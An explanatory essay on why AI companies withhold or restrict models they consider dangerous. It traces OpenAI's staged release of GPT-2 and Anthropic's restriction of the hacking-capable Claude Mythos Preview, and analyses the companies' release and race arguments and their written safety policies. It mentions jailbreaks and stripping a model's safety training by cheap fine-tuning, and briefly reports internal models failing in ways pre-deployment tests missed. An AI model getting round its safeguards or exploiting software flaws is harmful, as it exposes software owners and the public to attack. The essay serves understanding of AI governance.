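# Why AI companies withhold or restrict models they call dangerous, and the charge that their reasoning is self-fulfilling

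## Dangerous capabilities and the ways a model can be released

Some AI companies withhold or restrict models they consider dangerous. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, did so in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding flaws in software. Both companies said people could misuse the model to do harm. Some critics answer that the warnings are advertising, or that talk of danger helps bring the danger about. Others think a company should not be making this decision. Much of the disagreement depends on what makes a skill dangerous and how much control a company keeps once outsiders can use its model.

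A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, a very long list of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though the category has no sharp boundary. Regulators have used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for capability. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They add that the measure is coarse and that the ability it corresponds to changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

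### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

Defenders also want most of the skills that worry people in frontier models. This is usually called dual use, and software security is the clearest example.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as crash the machine or take it over. An exploit is code that makes use of the flaw. Someone who wants to protect a program and someone who wants to break into it both start by reading the code, guessing where the programmer made a mistake and testing the guess. Once they find a flaw, the defender reports it so that the program's maintainers can write a fix, or patch, while the attacker keeps it secret and writes an exploit. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter in April 2026 that an AI that is especially good at finding flaws for defenders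 is also easy to use for attacks, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

The most prized flaws are zero-day vulnerabilities, which a program's maintainers do not yet know about and so have had zero days to fix. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. According to The Decoder, the flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. A zero-day has no patch, and once one is released, each machine remains open to attack until its owner installs it. A defender who finds a flaw first therefore still needs time to get a patch written and installed.

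In biology, legitimate and harmful work overlap in knowledge and laboratory technique. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to turn a virus into a weapon both need to know how it enters cells, what helps it spread and why a culture keeps dying, and the wording of a question often doesn't show which of them is asking. Unlike a software attacker, a would-be biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory experience, which a chatbot cannot supply. But defence is slower in biology, because a new vaccine takes months or years to develop and test, and then people have to agree to take it, whereas a software company can sometimes ship a patch within days.

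A model can answer a dangerous question correctly without making anyone more dangerous, since the same answer may be in a textbook. The help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from other sources is called uplift. The obvious way to measure it is to give two groups the same task, one with the model and the other with only a search engine, and compare the results. Toh and Jain think that tests for uplift in biology, chemistry and computer attacks should count for more than training computation in deciding who may use the most capable systems.

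Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing tools and rival models already make possible. Suppose a new model is much better than a search engine at finding software flaws, but anyone can already download a rival that is just as good. The new model's uplift over the search engine is large, but the marginal risk of releasing it is small. Marginal risk is probably the right measure for a single release decision. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one somebody else published, each increase in risk looks small and nobody assesses the total increase.

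### From internal use to open weights

A company can release a model with a level of access between fully closed and fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, including those two extremes. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) builds on that work and calls the choice between open and closed, as release is often debated, a false dichotomy. For models with dangerous capabilities, the following five arrangements cover most of what companies do.

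| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | All use | Everything, including whether the model runs at all |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Use on its own servers; little if a partner holds the weights | Access through its servers; a copy in a partner's hands only by contract |
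| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Requests and answers, tied to a known user | The account, the safeguards and the model |
| Public access through the company's servers, with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers, often without certainty about who is asking | The same, though a banned user may come back under another name |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Nothing on downloaded copies | Nothing on downloaded copies |

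A company can easily stop mistakes when it keeps a model in-house, though the model can still do harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case from limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks. The company saw failures that its tests before deployment had not caught, so it paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

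When a developer shares a model with partners, its control over their access depends on where the weights are. It can cut off partners who reach the model over the internet, but if they receive a copy, it has to rely on their discretion. Solaiman regards such gated downloads as technically unreliable, because researchers share files and passwords within their circles and the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor them. Weights can also leak before a developer plans to publish them. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers, intending to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

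Vetted access and public access usually run on the same systems, but vetted users must pass a check on their identity and purpose. This check allows the company to relax its safeguards for a hospital's security team, for example, while keeping them tight for everyone else. These safeguards are measures against harmful use, such as automatic filters on requests and limits on how much one account may ask.

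Hosting a model lets a company see how people misuse it. OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through its own servers in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misuse such as political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies. It had capped the length of the model's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study then showed that such limits had little effect on violations. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figure for the misuse it missed. Still, a developer that had only published the weights would have had no logs to learn from and could not have stopped misuse by closing accounts.

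According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts a model can monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. When the weights are open, anyone can download a copy, and none of these controls works on it. The new holder can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. A safety test on the original model is therefore weak evidence of how safe modified versions will be. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers faces the same risk, but it can notice the misuse and shut the customer out.

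Open weights also bring benefits that more restricted releases cannot match. People can run the model privately on their own machines, adapt it to languages that big companies neglect, and examine it without asking permission. Solaiman particularly emphasises power, because every form of gating leaves the critical decisions with the organisation that controls access.

A company can relax restrictions on a model later, but it cannot take back weights it has published, so it has reason to start with tight restrictions when the danger is uncertain. That reason weakens once someone else can publish an equivalent model, a problem OpenAI faced in 2019.

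### The GPT-2 release of 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure nonprofit research group, announced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though often only after a few tries, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation online, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Citing these concerns, OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, and published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

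OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from a headline, not from that announcement. The day after the announcement, Cockburn (2019) reported in the British newspaper The Independent, under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, that the makers of GPT-2 considered it too dangerous to make public. The Next Web observed that coverage immediately focused on the decision to withhold the model, and that few outlets simply reported the research. In 2026 The Decoder printed the phrase in quotation marks as OpenAI's own declaration. The difference matters when people ask whether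 OpenAI was wrong, because voicing a concern and admitting doubt is a weaker claim than declaring a model too dangerous to release.

In May OpenAI gave its approach a name, staged release, and put out a version with about 350 million parameters while sharing the larger ones with selected partners. Its reasoning was an early case of thinking in marginal risk: the new version was riskier than the small one, but many groups could already train something like it. A version about half the size of the full model followed in August. The partners meanwhile supplied some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University found, as OpenAI reported that month, that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. (A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would.)

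By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and released their own models in stages.

That same August, two master's students at Brown University released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2 (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*). The students had no earlier experience in language modelling. They adapted another team's published code and estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce, and that they had shown it wasn't. They also thought that openly available models would help people detect machine-written text.

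OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Readers in a Cornell study had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the model. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but this was a research demonstration. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse so far. It had found discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no instances of anyone doing so. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

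The lack of a visible wave of abuse during those nine months could mean that the caution worked or that there had never been much to fear. The Brown replica is some evidence against the first explanation, since a model of similar quality had been free to download since August and no visible wave of abuse had followed. But the replica had been available for less than three months, and OpenAI could not see what people did in private.

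In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that everything on the 2019 list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later, and with less effect than he had expected. He thought misuse had grown when simple interfaces arrived, whereas OpenAI had been imagining attackers as skilled as itself. He also suspected that the slow release had backfired by provoking people to build and publish copies to prove OpenAI wrong. He doubted that restriction could have held for long anyway, because he roughly estimated that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250.

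The critic Gary Marcus sees the GPT-2 announcement as the first instance of a routine. Some of the people behind it later founded Anthropic, and in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* Marcus sums up their method as "scare, hype, release". OpenAI has moved some way towards its old critics. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, and links that caution to an earlier belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump.

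Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected that account when it appeared. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that no part of the decision rested on expecting a sudden jump. The company had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, and many security experts had thanked it. Brundage was more bothered by the burden of proof he saw in the new account, under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

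Brundage defends the decision based on what OpenAI could have known in February 2019, while the critics judge it by what happened afterward, so both can be right. Even Clark agreed with the critics on one point, writing that OpenAI had not run enough experiments to justify each of its warnings about misuse.

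## The companies' argument, step by step

Companies that call their own models dangerous rely on two arguments. The release argument is that a developer who believes its system could cause mass harm should withhold it or release it only under safeguards. The race argument is that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, so it is better for cautious developers to build it first. People treat them as one because the same executives tend to make both, but the release argument is about who may use a model once it exists, while the race argument is about whether to build it. Campaigners who want frontier development halted, for instance, agree with the companies about the danger but reject the race argument.

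### The release argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a long version of the release argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He starts from the computer scientist Bill Joy's point, made about 25 years earlier, that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and few people have had both. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that a capable enough model will "break the correlation between ability and motive" by giving the loner a virologist's skill.

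Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The model can do something that would help a person cause mass harm, and that few people can do without it.
2. If anyone could use the model freely, some of its users would want to cause such harm and would lack only the skill.
3. The harm would be so large that even a small chance of it outweighs what the public gains from unrestricted use.
4. The developer can make that chance much smaller by limiting who uses the model or what it will do for them.
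5. So the developer should withhold the model or release it only under safeguards.

The claim about motive is hard to test. Amodei's examples are the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin gas in Tokyo in 1995. All of them had some skill, so they show that ability and malice sometimes occur together. None used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. We can learn little from these cases about how many unskilled people would kill millions if they had step-by-step guidance from a model. Amodei worries that the number could be large but offers no estimate.

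For software, the argument needs less speculation about motive, because breaking into computers is profitable and many people already do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives as the reason for restricting it that its hacking skills can be used for both defense and attack. People can still dispute how much the model helps skilled attackers, and whether the kind of damage they could do justifies keeping it from everyone else.

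The claim that a developer can reduce the danger depends on the safeguards holding. Jailbreaks are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Amodei thinks that training a model to refuse is probably not enough to stop determined jailbreaks, and that a developer will need further layers of defence. The claim also depends on nobody else offering the same capability without restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with the race argument.

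### The race argument

Anthropic puts the race argument most briefly in a passage that kouteiheika, a sceptical commenter on a technology forum, quotes. The company there calls its position a "calculated bet": if powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, it would rather have developers who care about safety out in front than leave the lead to others. Spelled out, the bet has more parts than that sentence suggests:

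1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. How dangerous the result is depends on how its builders go about it.
3. A company can improve how the whole field builds AI only if its own models are at or near the frontier.
4. This company is more careful than the ones that would otherwise lead.
5. The good it does from that position outweighs the harm it does by speeding the field up.
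6. So this company should build frontier models, including dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the company needs to be at the frontier to do safety research. Many of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety techniques work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how a technique changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that people will need large models to prove it. OpenAI similarly claims in its 2018 Charter that it has to be at the leading edge of capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that comes close to building human-level AI first.

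In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is to show that careful practices are possible and let competition spread them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

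This is Amodei's own account, and Anthropic's influence is hard to separate from other pressures. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within about eight months. But governments were asking for such policies at the time, so the two companies might have written them anyway.

The claim to be more careful than one's rivals is awkward because any developer can make it, and Amodei seems aware of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the January essay, in which he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments because they control large data centres and can influence many millions of users. He also concedes that leading the field accelerates it. In defence, he points to Anthropic's record, which he says includes giving up revenue and parts of its commercial lead, as well as making "many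 mistakes".

Amodei calls stopping or pausing the development of powerful AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though only "infeasible" is about inevitability. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had similarly written in 2023 that stopping AI for good was neither possible nor desirable. Yet Amodei also wants democratic governments and companies to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. If they can slow AI down, then at most its eventual arrival is inevitable. When it arrives and who builds it first remain open, and both matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to withhold a model this year.

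Anthropic has also said when it would abandon the bet. The 2023 document describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In that case, it says, Anthropic's role would be to collect the evidence and warn others, and nobody should build such systems. Amodei repeats in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic acknowledges that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A company could therefore satisfy every other part of the argument and still find out too late that it should have stopped.

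### A worked example

Some invented figures show how the two arguments interact. Suppose that releasing a model to everyone without safeguards would bring $5 billion of benefit and a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so full release has an expected net loss of $5 billion. Safeguards annoy some legitimate users and cut the benefit to $4.5 billion, but they also cut the expected loss to $2 billion, which leaves an expected net gain of $2.5 billion. Withholding the model brings no benefit and no loss.

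The main premise of the race argument is that a rival will probably cause the same harm anyway. If the chance of that is 70%, the developer's choice affects only 30% of each expected loss. The loss counted against full release then falls from 10 to 3, and the loss counted against safeguarded release falls from 2 to 0.6.

| Option (all figures invented, in billions of dollars) | Benefit | Expected loss if no rival would cause it | Result | Expected loss if a rival has a 70% chance of causing it anyway | Result |
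|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 5 | 10 | −5 | 3 | +2 |
| Release under safeguards | 4.5 | 2 | +2.5 | 0.6 | +3.9 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Safeguarded release is best in both cases, but adding the rival makes withholding the worst choice, where before it was better than full release. Full release beats withholding once the chance that a rival causes the harm passes 50%. Adding the rival also shrinks the advantage of safeguarded release over full release from 7.5 to 1.9, and full release becomes the better choice once that chance passes about 94%. The premise of inevitability therefore helps a company justify building a dangerous model but weakens its case for keeping that model from the public.

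The calculation is also tilted in favour of release, because it discounts the harm and leaves the benefit alone. If a rival is about to put out an equally capable model, the public will get much of the benefit from the rival too. Apply the 70% discount to both sides and full release falls back to minus 1.5, safeguarded release to plus 0.75, and withholding is again better than full release. A developer who says "it will happen anyway" about the dangers ought to say it about the cures as well. (Its own revenue is another matter, since a rival's release doesn't pay its bills.)

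The developer has stopped counting most of the world's expected loss as its own, but that loss hasn't gone down. This is the usual drawback of judging a release by its marginal risk.

A company can hold both arguments consistently if it pays attention to timing. Withholding a model accomplishes more while the company is well ahead, because no rival can cause the same harm, and less as rivals catch up. Anthropic acted on this logic before it had a written policy. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began offering it to users when, as it wrote in March 2023, the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Anthropic worried more that showing off a strong model would speed up AI development than that customers would misuse it, but its reasoning about rivals was the same.

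### From arguments to written policies

No company can do this calculation with real numbers. In the example, full release breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% instead of 1%, and no existing test could tell those two apart. Companies have therefore written policies that replace the estimate with something they can test. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards, and the developer tests each new model against them. If a model has crossed a threshold, or the developer can't rule that out, the safeguards must be in place before release, and for some thresholds before further training.

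The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. It also promises exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. The other thresholds cover help with novel chemical or biological weapons, AI systems in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, and AI that automates research, but none covers cyberattacks.

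OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself, with two levels in each. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during its development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way and also covers cyberattacks. The written policies suggested that OpenAI or Google would be the first to restrict a model over its hacking skills.

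All three companies reserve some flexibility in case a rival is less careful. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind recommends some of its measures to the whole industry and writes that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's clause is the most elaborate and dates from a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026.

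These clauses put the 70% from the worked example into company rules. OpenAI's condition about overall risk limits the discount, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, and it has a product waiting to be released.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic had promised such a policy in its 2023 statement of views, announcing plans to develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. Under the first version, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause and a set of capability levels, each with required protections. From October 2024, however,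 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic justified the change by describing a collective action problem, and the current version keeps that explanation. It argues that if one developer pauses development to build protections while others continue without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. This applies the race argument to safeguards as well as to building models. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the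 company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in comments to Business Insider.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain or improve its protections against known chemical and biological weapons. For the more advanced thresholds, it recommends much more than it promises. For example, it says that once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a major state couldn't use or steal a model to cause catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations alone.

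Some reports described the new policy as a promise to match competitors' safety efforts, which is too simple. Anthropic does promise to delay a model in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead, and it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. In the other, every competitor with a comparable model has strong protections, and Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, and the bar for that is very high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress. (Doubling here means two years of progress in one. If systems normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold.)

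That leaves out the case the race argument is about, where a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic mainly promises openness and procedure. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers create anyway, it must explain the comparison and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company. It also undertakes to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small, which is a sensible precaution but much easier than pausing because of the risk.

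Anthropic's critics had taken the old promise seriously, and some felt misled. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and had told him to hold Anthropic to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic, but that it was more honest to drop the promise openly now than to break it quietly later or rewrite it just before a release.

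### The decision that did not come from the policy

On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Mythos Preview. Neither the policy nor the system card links the two events. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic restricted it to selected partners for defensive work.

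Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company judged that catastrophic risk from the model was still low. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it thought the risk would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The promises to delay apply only above that threshold, so they did not cover this model.

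A company can call catastrophic risk low and still hold a model back, because it uses the word "catastrophic" narrowly. Anthropic's policy defines it as harm on the scale of a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A separate document that Anthropic maintains to comply with regulations sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion of damage. A wave of computer break-ins at hospitals and banks could easily do that much financial damage without threatening humanity. Most people would want a developer to avoid that too, but the policy has no threshold for it.

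The policy still had some effect on Mythos Preview. Anthropic applied its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons to the model and published the risk analysis that the policy requires. But the decision that made the model famous did not come from the policy. Anthropic's record of changes shows that, five days before publishing the system card, the company clarified that it was free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. The policy therefore sets a minimum, and Anthropic went well beyond it with Mythos Preview.

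That is encouraging about Anthropic's willingness to hold back, but less encouraging about written rules. A company that restricts a model at its own discretion can lift the restriction the same way, and outsiders have no threshold to check the decision against. A firm rule would help only for as long as the company kept it. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, as long as the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, and the commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years. The policies still have some value, because outsiders can see when a company drops a written promise.

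By the end of the year Anthropic had unilaterally taken steps it had earlier declined to promise. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that Amodei announced in the November essay that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary and wants legislation that would hold every frontier developer to similar principles. Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).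 The July version of its policy was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

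## Withholding a model and giving it to defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. No written rule required Anthropic to withhold the model, so the case for doing so rests on what the company had seen it do and what it expected other developers to build.

### What Anthropic had seen

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic describe the tests that alarmed the company. They put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". On its own, the model read the code, guessed where the flaws were, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. It found thousands of flaws that it rated as serious.

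Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. The company's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could already find plenty of flaws but almost never turned one into a working attack. Starting from flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in 250, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can usually fix a flaw without one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

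Anthropic also saw how little skill the model's user needed. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit by morning. The release argument depends on some people wanting to do harm and lacking only the skill. Whether a model can make up for that lack is hard to test safely in biology, but here Anthropic could observe it in its own staff.

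This ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every other leading developer is also pursuing. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for it. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and judged it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

### Why not release it with safeguards, or keep it in-house?

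Anthropic could have offered the model to everyone and blocked dangerous requests. It sorts cybersecurity requests into three groups. It expects almost no innocent reason for requests in the first group, such as writing a computer worm. Those in the second, such as developing exploits, have some legitimate uses but could do great damage. The third, which includes looking for vulnerabilities, is mostly ordinary security work. For a general release, the company planned to block the first group and most of the second. But an attacker can start with requests in the third group, and a filter strict enough to block those would also block many people trying to protect their own software.

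In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. The public release, under new safeguards, came in June.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thought Anthropic should release the model straight away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, quotes him arguing that keeping models for internal use is risky and that a developer learns much more from general release. Barak suggested that Anthropic begin with a version that refused too many security requests, or that passed the risky ones to a weaker model, as OpenAI had done with its coding tool Codex. Mowshowitz replied that defenders first needed time to secure at least the major systems.

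The same post includes damage estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who stressed that he was no expert on cyberattacks and had low confidence in his numbers. He guessed that if Anthropic had published the model's weights, the damage would have been hundreds of billions of dollars, with a substantial chance of about a trillion. If Anthropic had instead offered public access through its own servers, with whatever safeguards it could build in a few weeks of hard work, he guessed the damage would have been tens of billions. So even hasty safeguards might prevent most of the damage, which supports Barak's case. But tens of billions is still a lot of damage to accept in order to release a few months earlier.

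Keeping the model entirely in-house would have avoided that harm for a while, but it would also have left the flaws in place. Anthropic would have known about thousands of flaws in other people's software while other developers worked towards models that could find the same ones. It would also have kept the means to exploit them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Reporting the flaws makes those exploits less valuable, because they stop working once the flaws they rely on are fixed.

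Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect the same of language models in the long run. In the short run, they think attackers could gain the advantage if developers release models carelessly, and Anthropic's programme for defenders is meant to protect software during that period.

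### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners for the programme of the same name. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four make hardware (Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom) and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source code. Many people outside the programme use software from these organisations, so a fix by one of them can protect those people too.

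The partners may use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure the computers on their networks, and run penetration tests (attacks staged with the owner's permission). Anthropic monitors this traffic with classifiers but doesn't block it, since a partner may have a good reason to ask for an exploit. It therefore relies on its choice of partners and on noticing misuse after it starts.

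Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they send to the model and $125 per million it writes. The search that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, so the full $100 million could pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. The credits are for Anthropic's own product, though, and the company's cash donations were much smaller. It gave $2.5 million to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, to help maintainers, many of them volunteers, cope with the change.

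Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days, as far as it could disclose the details, on what it had learned and what the partners had fixed. The May update came about halfway through that period. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be better suited to run the work in the longer term.

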